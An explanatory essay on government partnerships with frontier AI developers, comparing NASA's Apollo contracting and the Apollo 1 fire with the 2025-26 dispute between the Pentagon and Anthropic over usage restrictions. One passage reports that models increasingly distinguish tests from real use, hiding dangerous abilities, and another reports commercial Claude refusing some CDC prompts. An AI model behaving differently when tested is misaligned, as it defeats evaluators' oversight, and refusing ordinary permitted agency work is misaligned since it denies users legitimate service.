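# Public-private partnerships in frontier AI: how governments work with private developers, and who sets the standards

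## Governments, private AI developers and the question of who decides

Public-private partnerships in frontier AI are arrangements between governments and the companies that build the most capable AI models. Governments buy the models, test them before release and offer research facilities or security help in return for access. In the United States, officials have also discussed taking shares in the companies. The companies supply the models and employ most of the people who know how to build them. Because the companies began this work themselves, largely with private money, no founding contract or statute set how far a government may direct it.

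### Who builds frontier AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses "frontier AI" to mean particularly capable general-purpose AI. General-purpose models can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing images, whereas older systems each did one. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

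That meaning shifts as the technology improves, but lawmakers need a fixed threshold. California set one in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. An H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so a single chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold. Developers reach it by running tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once for weeks or months. According to Bengio and colleagues, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

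Few organisations can spend that much on one product, and nearly all of those that do are companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models from 2025. Industry alone produced 87, universities alone produced one, and most of the rest were joint work. OpenAI led with 19, ahead of Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. The list is hand-picked and therefore incomplete, but industry would still be far ahead of universities even if many of the choices about which models are notable were different.

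Computing power has also shifted from the public sector to private companies. Government and academic laboratories ran many of the leading early machines, including the American supercomputer Summit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the private share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7. However, the companies that develop AI models do not always own the machines they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a handful of very large technology companies, chiefly Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, own most of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A government that wants influence over a developer may therefore find that the company supplying the developer's computing power has influence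 too.

Other governments have tried to secure a role in AI by spending on computing projects. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest, and sales to these projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI found that companies, rather than states, appear to own most of the hardware in these projects.

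Skilled staff are harder to obtain than chips. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes AI researchers as the scarcest and most valuable labour inside AI companies. The companies also withhold much of what those researchers learn. Developers released 80 of the 95 models Stanford HAI covered without their training code, and Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers know little about how companies build and safeguard the most advanced systems. Policymakers know least about the models that companies use only internally.

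Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give governments an alternative to the leading companies. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best of these models six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. This lag hardly matters for much office work, but an agency defending networks against an opponent with the newest model would be at a disadvantage.

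### What a government can do about them

A government that wants something from a frontier developer can go about it in five ways.

A government agency can buy access to a model as any large customer would. Its influence then comes from the terms it can negotiate and from the threat to take its money elsewhere. Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over such terms.

Governments and private developers can share research and facilities, with each side contributing something the other lacks, such as public laboratories, classified knowledge, electricity or models. Stix and colleagues suggest that a company could tell the government about the systems it uses internally in exchange for energy and stronger security.

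Governments can carry out pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it. In the United States, this work falls to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary way for developers to give the government early access to their models.

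A government can regulate companies by imposing duties on them whether or not they agree. SB 53 does this for developers of frontier models.

Finally, a government can take shares in a company or take it over entirely. The US government already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places outright seizure at the far end of a range of controls. It argues that the United States is already undergoing "soft nationalization", in which the government uses many policy tools to increase its control over private developers without taking ownership.

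One government usually plays several of these roles at once. The Cairo Review describes the US government in mid-2026 as an evaluator, early user, cybersecurity coordinator and national-security partner, but not an owner or operator. These roles can conflict, because a defence ministry that badly wants a new model has a reason to hope that government testers find nothing wrong with it.

### Partnerships and contracts

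The term "public-private partnership" comes from roads, hospitals and waterworks, and people use it loosely. The World Bank's *PPP Online Reference Guide* says no single definition is accepted internationally. Its own fairly strict definition is a long-term contract for a public asset or service, in which the private side carries significant risk and management responsibility and is paid according to performance. Ordinary outsourcing does not meet this definition. A guide from The Commonwealth gives the example of rubbish collection on a contract of two or three years, where the government keeps almost all the risk. Other definitions are much broader. In a 2008 passage quoted in PPP Certification's guide for practitioners, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote that the term covers everything from informal partnerships to joint venture companies.

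The strict definition of a public-private partnership would exclude most AI arrangements between governments and companies, including testing agreements in which neither side pays the other. The broad definition is more useful because it covers any lasting arrangement in which a government and a company share the work, cost, risk or control of a project. One form, the contractor model, is an especially important comparison. In this model, which NASA used for the Apollo programme, a government agency sets the goal and the requirements, private firms build to them, and the agency supervises and accepts the work.

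Contracts differ most in who pays when the work costs more than expected. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the firm's allowable costs and adds a fee, so the government carries the risk of overruns. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed price, so the firm carries that risk. Suppose a firm expects a satellite to cost $100 million and wants $7 million in profit, but the costs reach $130 million. Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee, the government pays $137 million, provided its contracting officer approved the overrun. Under a fixed-price contract for $107 million, the firm loses $23 million.

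Cost-plus contracts are meant for work that nobody can yet describe, though they give the firm little reason to economise. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 16.3* (2026), part of the rulebook for US government purchasing, allows them only when the agency cannot define its requirements well enough for a fixed price, or when nobody can estimate the costs accurately. It also forbids them for commercial products, which agencies must normally buy at a fixed price under *Subpart 16.2*. An agency that pays for a model already on the market will therefore tend to use a fixed-price contract, which brings the least paperwork and gives the agency little occasion to examine the developer's work.

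A cost-plus contract also requires in-house competence, meaning government staff who can manage the contract and have the technical skill to specify, supervise and judge the contractor's work. A coast guard without its own naval architects, for example, has to take a shipyard's word that it needs more steel.

Some arrangements involve no purchase. A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intended cooperation, usually without enforceable duties or payment. A health ministry and a developer might sign one about trying a model in hospitals, and either could withdraw a week later. The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is a similar arrangement under a different name. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire external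 auditors by 31 December. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

### Where standards come from

A standard is a rule or measure for judging a product or practice. Standards for AI come from five sources and differ in whom they bind.

A legislature can write a standard into law, as California did with its threshold of 10^26 operations, and it then applies throughout the jurisdiction. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, can convene experts to agree on a standard, which companies may adopt or ignore until a law or contract makes it compulsory. A contract can also set a standard itself, such as a limit on how often a system may fail, but it binds only the parties who signed.

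Company policy is the fourth source, and a very productive one in AI. In its usage policy, a developer tells customers what they may do with its models. In its safety framework, it states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. A company can generally rewrite its policies unless a law or contract fixes the terms.

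Standards also arise when enough people adopt the same measure without being ordered to. Epoch AI reports computing power in "H100-equivalents", a unit that compares chips, including those made by Nvidia's competitors, with Nvidia's H100. It divides a chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips, so a million chips 2.3 times as fast as the H100 count as 2.3 million. Stanford HAI also uses the unit.

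In practice, the sources of AI standards overlap. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they incorporate national and international standards, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls the act an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability. The act makes publication compulsory, but each company still writes its own framework, so its legal duties can depend on a text it wrote itself.

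### Four questions for any arrangement

Labels such as "partnership" or "regulation" therefore reveal rather little about where control lies. Four plainer questions do better:

1. Who writes the requirements?
2. Who checks that they are met?
3. Who can stop the work?
4. Who keeps the results?

When a city commissions a bridge in the traditional way, its engineers specify four lanes, a maximum load and a life of a hundred years, and they take the rules on steel and concrete from a national code. A builder agrees a price. City inspectors sample the concrete and test the span before it opens, and the city's engineer can halt construction if a sample fails. The city owns the finished bridge and the drawings. This arrangement favours the city on standards, testing, the power to stop work and ownership, but only as long as it employs people who can read a test report. If it has let its engineers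 go, it still has the right to inspect but will in effect be accepting the builder's own results.

Now suppose the city is short of money and signs a 30-year partnership of the kind the World Bank describes. A consortium designs, finances and runs the bridge. The city specifies what the bridge must achieve, perhaps that all lanes stay open 98% of the time, and the consortium decides how. The city then measures closures and cuts payments if the consortium misses the target. It can still end the contract, though that would probably be very expensive, and the consortium keeps the tolls until the bridge passes to the city. A sensible city may accept this shift of control to the consortium, because the consortium now carries risks that it is better placed to manage.

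Frontier AI mostly resembles a third case, in which a company has already built a bridge for its own customers and the city wants to send ambulances across it. The company wrote the requirements, designed the bridge, did the first round of checks, and will keep ownership. The city is too late to shape the original design, but it can bargain over the conditions of crossing, ask to send an inspector, or pass a law.

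AI is harder to check than the comparison suggests. Engineers broadly agree on what makes a bridge strong and can measure it. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing of AI models before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. They define an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation complies with relevant standards, which requires those standards to exist. Under the White House accord, however, the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for having minimum internal standards in place. Oversight can also fail through regulatory capture, in which a public rule-maker serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. An agency that depends on the industry for its expertise is exposed to this risk.

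For much of 2026, the United States had no settled rules on who could stop frontier AI work. After the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, the Cairo Review found it unclear who had the authority to release, delay or restrict a frontier model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not published its framework for such models, which left outsiders unsure which ones it covered.

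## How NASA ran Apollo through private contractors

In July 1969, two American astronauts landed on the Moon in a craft built by the aircraft maker Grumman. Boeing, North American Aviation, Douglas and IBM built their rocket. NASA, the US civilian space agency, chose the route, set the requirements and supervised the work, but built almost none of the flight hardware itself. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose Apollo as the pattern for a national AI programme, and put its cost at about 0.4% of US economic output a year.

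### Money and people

Most of NASA's money went to private firms, and comparatively little went to its own salaries. *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (Levine, 1982), an official history of the agency's administration, reports that NASA placed $337 million in contracts and other awards in the 1960 fiscal year, and that firms received 52% of it. By 1965 the total had reached $5.19 billion and the firms' share 79%. Most of the rest went to other government agencies, universities and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology ran for NASA. The firms' share rose to 83% in 1967.

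Most of NASA's workforce was also outside the government. At the start of 1966, about 420,000 people worked directly or indirectly for the agency. By that June the number had fallen to 396,000, of whom about 36,000 were government employees, or one for every ten outside workers. By 1969 the total was down to 218,000. NASA would have found it much harder to cut about half its workforce in three years if it had employed everyone itself.

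Those figures cover everything NASA did, including weather satellites and planetary probes. Apollo alone received more than $2.5 billion in 1965, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme's spacecraft. Apollo's managers expected to need more than $3 billion in each of the next few years. The Saturn rockets cost $9.3 billion to develop. In September 1964 Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager, warned that on current trends Apollo would cost more than $20 billion in total and miss its deadline.

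American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* puts the number of Apollo contractors at more than 500. Any such count depends on how many tiers of subcontractors it includes. Levine estimates that NASA's main contractors passed 40 to 50% of the money in major development contracts to subcontractors.

### From the goal to the finished spacecraft

In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of getting an astronaut to the Moon's surface and safely home again by the end of the 1960s. In June 1962 NASA's managers settled on lunar-orbit rendezvous, in which the main craft stays in orbit around the Moon while a small lander takes two of the three astronauts down and back. This decision largely determined what the companies would have to build: a command module for the crew, a service module with the main engine, a separate lander, and a rocket big enough to lift all three.

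During 1963, NASA headquarters and its contractors drafted a specification book for the whole programme, setting out what each piece had to do. Some requirements were precise enough to design from. For example, a single astronaut had to be able to bring the craft home from any point in the mission. But engineers had not yet studied many of the systems in enough detail to specify them, and Apollo Explorer describes numerous pages stamped "TBD", for "to be determined". The book also required designers to minimise the risk of fire in the cabin, which NASA had told North American to fill with pure oxygen.

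NASA usually negotiated its contracts, because taking the lowest sealed bid works only when the buyer can describe the product exactly. Staff at a NASA field centre drew up a plan and invited proposals, which an evaluation board then ranked. For contracts of $5 million or more, the head of NASA made the final choice. Price often mattered less than confidence in the firm. Boeing won the contract for Lunar Orbiter, an uncrewed craft that photographed the Moon, with the highest of five bids, partly because it had managed missile work well and could assemble a strong team. Douglas won the contract for a rocket stage although its proposal cost $5.44 million more than a rival's. NASA's first head, Keith Glennan, wanted more than one company to learn the new technology.

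It is debatable how much real competition there was. Between 1958 and 1965, NASA awarded 16 of its 76 largest contracts without convening a board, either because only one firm could do the work or because the contract continued an earlier one. Edward Roberts of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that NASA had in effect chosen many winners beforehand, and that the formal scores merely justified the choice. NASA officials rejected this. Levine's figures can't settle the matter, since a board may score every proposal carefully and still choose the firm everyone expected.

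In 1961 most of NASA's development contracts paid the contractor's costs plus a fixed fee. This was hard to avoid when the product kept changing. NASA first ordered the J-2 engine for a two-stage rocket, with a firing time of 250 seconds, but eventually needed it to fire for more than 500. Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides would have had to renegotiate each time the requirements changed. But under the fixed fee, a contractor earned the same amount whether it worked well or badly.

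From 1962, NASA therefore moved towards incentive contracts, in which the fee rises or falls with results. For example, a satellite might have an expected cost of $100 million and a fee of $7 million, with the firm gaining or losing 20 cents for every dollar it saves or overspends. The fee would rise to $9 million if the work cost $90 million, and fall to $5 million if it cost $110 million. By mid-1966, NASA was managing about 200 incentive contracts. The consultants Booz, Allen and Hamilton studied 15 of them, worth $1.5 billion, and found that these contracts produced better results on delivery and performance than fixed fees did. However, the consultants found little relation between the incentives and how hard the contractors tried. Firms were usually more anxious to win the next contract or, in crewed spaceflight, to avoid failing in public. The consultants also concluded that no form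 of contract could do much about some causes of rising costs.

Once work began, NASA needed people at its contractors' plants. From 1962 to 1967 it kept a management unit inside North American's plant at Downey, California, where the company built the command module. Elsewhere it relied heavily on the Defense Department, whose staff were administering about 1,700 NASA contracts worth $11.7 billion by mid-1966. Defense staff could look after government property and approve smaller subcontracts, but only NASA could change a contract's terms.

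Design changes were a constant danger, because one company's heavier lander or longer cable could spoil another company's part. George Mueller, who took over crewed spaceflight at NASA in the autumn of 1963, brought in Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had run the Minuteman missile programme. Phillips introduced the Air Force's methods of configuration management: keeping an exact record of each item's design and requiring approval for any change. Separate documents described every point where one organisation's equipment met another's, and NASA kept the master set at its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Phillips's office had broad authority, including over engineering, purchasing and testing. It could not move the deadline and would not knowingly compromise safety, so when these goals conflicted with the budget, it usually let costs rise.

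Finally, NASA tested the hardware before accepting it. When problems appeared in the rocket's second stage, which North American built, Marshall's engineers began taking every delivered stage apart to examine each piece. Production nearly stopped, and James Webb, who had succeeded Glennan as head of NASA, told them to trust American industry. According to American Spacecraft, one engineer answered by producing a rag like those they had been finding inside the hardware. The story rests partly on a 1987 interview, so the details may have been embellished over the years. The two sides compromised on a "10 percent rule", under which NASA would spend a tenth of its funding on its own expertise and on checking contractors.

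### Why NASA kept its own engineers

Marshall's engineers could take a rocket stage apart because they knew how to build one. Their director, Wernher von Braun, had led rocket development in Germany and then for the US Army, which did much of its own design and construction. He kept strong laboratories and workshops at Marshall and called this his "dirty hands" philosophy, according to American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn*.

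Levine argues that NASA did some engineering itself mainly because it could not otherwise choose or supervise contractors. Good engineers also wanted to work on hardware, and would not stay at an agency that gave them only reports to read.

In 1962 a committee under David Bell, Kennedy's budget director, made the general case for this kind of competence. Its members, including Webb and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, ran the agencies that spent most of the government's research money, so they unsurprisingly wanted contracting to continue. More than 80% of federally funded research and development already took place outside the government. But the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report, held that full-time officials who answered to the president and Congress had to decide what work to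 do, who should do it, when, and at what cost. They also had to supervise the work and judge the results.

The committee argued that officials cannot make such decisions unless they understand the technical advice they receive. If they don't, their advisers are in effect making the decisions, which the committee called "de facto technical decisionmaking". To keep people who understand the advice, it said, the government needs its own laboratories with difficult and interesting work. The committee believed that the growth of contracting had already damaged these laboratories, because contractors offered better pay and took the best assignments.

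It also warned that even if each decision to hire a contractor was sensible, together they could leave the government unable to manage its own programmes. An agency might hire one firm to test valves, another to plan the tests and a third to interpret the results, and be left with no staff who could tell whether a valve was faulty.

Pay was the most obvious obstacle. Between 1955 and early 1960, NASA and its predecessor lost more than 250 experienced staff to industry, 73 of them to three companies. Kennedy (1962) sent the committee's findings to Congress and urged it to bring federal salaries closer to private ones. Congress partly did so that year. It had already allowed NASA to fill several hundred senior posts outside the normal pay rules.

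Levine doubts that the Bell Report changed NASA's thinking much, since Webb had signed it and the agency already accepted its main principle. The report still made some reforms easier to carry out, particularly the move away from fixed fees. Its standard is also useful for judging NASA, because the agency was about to hire private companies to help supervise other private companies.

### Hiring firms to supervise other firms

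Apollo was more complicated than NASA's earlier crewed programmes, and headquarters did not have enough systems engineers, who work out how the parts of a project should function together. Seamans later told Levine that NASA had first planned to do this work itself. But it could not recruit people of the quality it wanted, or get permission for enough posts.

In March 1962 the telephone company AT&T set up a subsidiary called Bellcomm to work solely for NASA. Bellcomm never had more than 200 staff. It prepared specifications, analysed possible flight paths and evaluated proposed experiments, at a cost of about $91 million over ten years. General Electric had a much larger contract, worth $670 million by mid-1968. It eventually called for almost a thousand people, who monitored reliability and designed and ran the equipment that tested each spacecraft before launch.

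Many people in NASA's field centres disliked this arrangement. They welcomed General Electric's test equipment but didn't want a contractor telling government engineers how to put their vehicles together. A General Electric manager recalled that staff in Houston saw his people as "Headquarters spies". Houston's flight planners, who had been calculating routes for two years before Bellcomm arrived, also complained that Bellcomm gave headquarters out-of-date information, which they then had to correct. Apollo Explorer nevertheless credits Bellcomm with useful studies of almost every part of the programme, and Bellcomm's engineers were among the first to press for pinpoint landings.

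Conflicts of interest were another worry. Bell's committee had said that a firm that advised the government on a system should not also build major parts of it. NASA therefore barred General Electric from becoming a main contractor for Apollo's rockets or spacecraft, but the company could still make much of the test equipment it was helping NASA specify.

The more serious objection was that NASA had handed over its judgment. One critic claimed that Bellcomm had in effect supplied the reasons for choosing lunar-orbit rendezvous. Levine rejects this because a large part of NASA already favoured that route by the end of 1961, almost three months before Bellcomm existed. That is a good answer to the charge that Bellcomm made the decision, but Bellcomm did supply some of the arguments, since its first assignments were to help study the possible routes and then to help defend the one NASA chose.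 An agency in this position may still make its own decisions but become less able to explain them without help.

### North American Aviation and the Apollo 1 fire

North American Aviation was Apollo's most important contractor. It was building the command and service modules and the second stage of the Saturn V rocket, and its Rocketdyne division made the rocket's main engines. By late 1965 both the spacecraft and the second stage were behind schedule and over budget, and Mueller asked Phillips to find out why.

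Phillips took a team of government specialists to the company from 22 November to 6 December 1965. In a letter to its president, J. L. Atwood, Phillips wrote that he could find no solid reason for confidence in the company's future performance (Phillips 1965, *Phillips Report*). The company had rescheduled an important test article for the second stage five times, delaying it by more than a year in total. Its cost estimate for a set of ten stages had more than tripled. The first spacecraft meant to carry a crew had slipped by more than a year, even though NASA had relaxed the schedule several times and cancelled seven other test and flight craft.

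The team blamed management more than technology. North American's programme managers directly controlled less than half of the labour on their programmes. Each department set its own schedule and budget, and when the work fell behind, the company changed the plan to match. Phillips thought the company could do better work with fewer people. Workmanship was also poor, and NASA's inspectors found many faults that the company's own inspectors had missed.

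Mueller added an angrier letter of his own, saying he had "absolutely no confidence that future commitments will be met". He wrote that after four and a half years and more than half a billion dollars, the company had yet to fire a second stage with its flight systems working. One stage had left the factory with an estimated 21,000 hours of work still to do, and the figure had since passed 50,000.

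NASA's demands were milder than its language. It gave North American until the end of January 1966 to explain how it would improve, and planned a second visit in March. It put off an incentive contract for the rocket stage but went ahead with the one for the spacecraft. Phillips offered suggestions on staffing and organisation but left the remedies to the company. This kept the roles of customer and contractor separate, and NASA had few alternatives anyway. It had considered a second supplier for the engines, but any new company would have needed years to catch up, and the deadline was four years away. Time magazine reported, however, that NASA at one point forced North American to cut 3,000 jobs and assigned extra inspectors to the work.

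NASA also pressed for speed. Its crewed spaceflight managers designed incentive contracts that put schedule first, cost second and performance third, because a firm deadline forced both sides to decide exactly what they were building. One manager pointed out that there was no sense in delivering an unsatisfactory product on time, but a contractor could still fairly conclude that NASA cared most about the date.

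On 27 January 1967, fire broke out in the sealed command module at Cape Kennedy, Florida, as the crew of the first Apollo flight rehearsed their launch. It killed all three men, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. Pure oxygen filled the cabin, and many materials burn fiercely in it. The test had seemed safe because the rocket held no fuel. The mission, which NASA numbered 204, later became known as Apollo 1. NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board* states that North American had finished the spacecraft's basic structure at Downey in September 1965, two months before Phillips and his team came to inspect the company.

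NASA appointed a review board under Floyd Thompson, the head of its Langley Research Center. The board severely criticised both NASA and its contractor, North American, although most of its members worked for NASA and many reporters had predicted that the public would never hear the full story. It concluded that the fire probably started with an electrical fault, which investigators would most likely never identify. It found deficiencies in the command module's design, workmanship and quality control, and a good deal of flammable material near possible ignition sources. North American was responsible for much of this. But the board also found that the organisations in charge of the test "failed to identify it as being hazardous", as quoted in Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. Because NASA had not classed the test as dangerous, its launch centre had not taken the usual precautions for a dangerous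 test. A Senate committee's account in NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) states that neither NASA nor the contractor had recognised the hazard.

The board's findings are particularly damaging to NASA because the agency had already considered the risk of fire. It had ordered the pure oxygen, and its specifications required designers to minimise the danger. But nobody closely restricted the amount or placement of flammable material in the cabin. Enforcing the requirement was partly the job of the government's own engineers.

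Phillips's review criticised North American for poor workmanship and weak inspection, but its main findings concerned delays, costs and management, not the danger of fire. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays a Senate memo about the review, judges that it had little direct bearing on the disaster. The review mattered politically because Webb apparently did not know that the report existed until after the fire, and Congress learned that NASA had not kept it fully informed. Webb then refused to give Congress some key documents about North American's contract, saying that disclosure would harm NASA's dealings with its contractors. The people who checked North American's work therefore knew much more about its troubles than the people who were supposed to check NASA.

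NASA and North American redesigned the command module. They removed much of the flammable material, fitted a hatch the crew could open quickly, and replaced the pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. The first Apollo crew flew in October 1968, 21 months after the fire.

NASA also changed how it supervised the programme, mainly by hiring another company. It had intended to give North American a contract for checking that the rocket and spacecraft worked together, but after the fire it gave the work to Boeing. Boeing built the rocket's first stage, so it was reviewing a system that included its own product. NASA tried to limit the problem by making the role advisory and excluding work that another main Apollo contractor was already doing. Boeing's work was useful, and included searching the spacecraft for "sneak circuits", or unintended electrical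 paths. Engineers in Houston had always wanted to do this but had never had enough people.

In late 1968, when Mueller asked his three centre directors about phasing out these support contracts, all three wanted more engineers of their own. Robert Gilruth, who ran the Houston centre, said it had developed "practically no engineering competence" in reliability and quality assurance, an admission that bears out the warning in the Bell Report. He accepted that NASA could never have hired enough people to run Apollo alone, but thought it should have hired more than it did. Between mid-1962 and May 1968, the number of contract workers in support services grew from about 3,500 to 31,500, while NASA's own staff grew from 23,500 to 33,200. Levine concludes that NASA kept control of the programme and had no real alternative to these contracts, which is probably right given the tight deadline. By late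 1968, though, budgets were falling, and NASA could not easily replace the contractors with permanent staff.

### Who controlled Apollo

The president set the goal, and NASA wrote the requirements, chose the route and decided the main features of every vehicle. Contractors supplied much of the detail and sometimes helped define whole systems, but they needed NASA's approval to change an agreed design.

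The manufacturer's inspectors checked the work first, followed by inspectors from NASA or the Defense Department, and then by NASA's test engineers and the companies NASA hired to help them. These groups caught many bad parts, but they did not prevent the Apollo 1 fire because they had all overlooked the same danger.

NASA could stop the work by rejecting hardware, postponing a flight or ending a contract, and Congress could cut off the money. Postponing a flight was the most practical option, and NASA put off crewed flights for 21 months after the Apollo 1 fire. Dismissing North American would have been much harder because no other company was ready to take over, and waiting for one would almost certainly have meant missing the deadline.

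NASA owned the Apollo spacecraft, and the law that founded the agency gave it title to inventions that contractors made while doing its development work. Decades later it accepted a weaker position when it began to buy launches as a service from companies that kept their own rockets. Even under Apollo, however, much of the practical knowledge stayed with the firms. When NASA wanted ten improved Delta rockets, it negotiated only with the existing manufacturer, because a new one would have cost $10 million to $20 million more and taken up to two and a half years longer. Without that manufacturer's experience, NASA would have struggled even to write the specifications.

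## Buying frontier AI and deciding how it may be used

NASA wrote much of Apollo's specification before its contractors built the hardware. By contrast, a US agency that wants a frontier model licenses one that a company has already trained for other customers, and the developer's usage policy comes with it. In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic refused to drop two, and by March 2026 they were in court over what a government may do to a supplier that rejects its terms.

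### What comes with a licence

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using a version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of the two resulting lawsuits, describes the product in unusual detail.

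Anthropic limits what customers do with Claude in several ways. It trains the model to follow certain values, so Claude may refuse a harmful request. It also requires customers to agree to a usage policy. Alongside the commercial version, it runs safeguards that can detect dangerous activity and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the government version, the safeguard only scores prompts for risk and can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

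For defence work, the usage policy is only a contractual promise. Anthropic can't enforce it technically or see the department's prompts. If an officer used Claude Gov for a forbidden purpose and the model didn't refuse, Anthropic would probably find out only if somebody told it.

A model trained to refuse some requests can stop a user when a contract can't. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its suppliers to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or even careless, but government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly in their case against the company.

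The government checks a model itself before using it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. The Pentagon also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work. Once a model is in place, Anthropic can't alter it or switch it off. Updating it means replacing the whole model with a newly trained one, which also needs approval. The Pentagon therefore had firm control over which model it ran, but it couldn't take the model apart, as NASA's engineers had done with rocket stages, to find out why it behaved as it did.

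### The contracts of 2025

In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made awards of up to $200 million each to four frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Anthropic's two-year award paid for integrating AI into the department's work.

A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an award, and it may spend far less. The government initially committed only about $2 million under OpenAI's award. The four ceilings total $800 million, less than a sixth of the value of NASA's contracts and other awards in 1965, not adjusted for inflation.

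Civilian agencies can buy AI through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates deals for the whole government. In August 2025 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic at $1, and with Google at 47 cents per agency. Anthropic's offer covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. The companies presumably hoped that officials would come to rely on their models before prices rose. At these prices, an agency can't put much pressure on the seller by threatening to withhold payment.

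### The quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic

By January 2026 the usage policy for defence work was already looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and strike a target by itself.

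In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. His objection on weapons was mainly technical. He said Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI enabled things that existing law "was not written to address".

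On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. After that, exempting Anthropic would have meant departing from a general policy.

Meanwhile, a military operation had made the Pentagon more suspicious of Anthropic. Media reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the later appeal ruling, describes these reports. Michael wrote that the episode made him question whether Anthropic might stop its software from working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to its technology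 being used in the operation. It is unclear whether the Anthropic executive who raised the matter was worried about the law, the ethics or Claude's ability to do the work.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government could not do without it.

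Amodei refused in public on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both announcements came on social media, before the formal paperwork. Michael finished a four-page memo on the risk on 2 March. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that Anthropic received two letters on 4 March designating it a supply-chain risk, each under a different law. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying they were "very close here".

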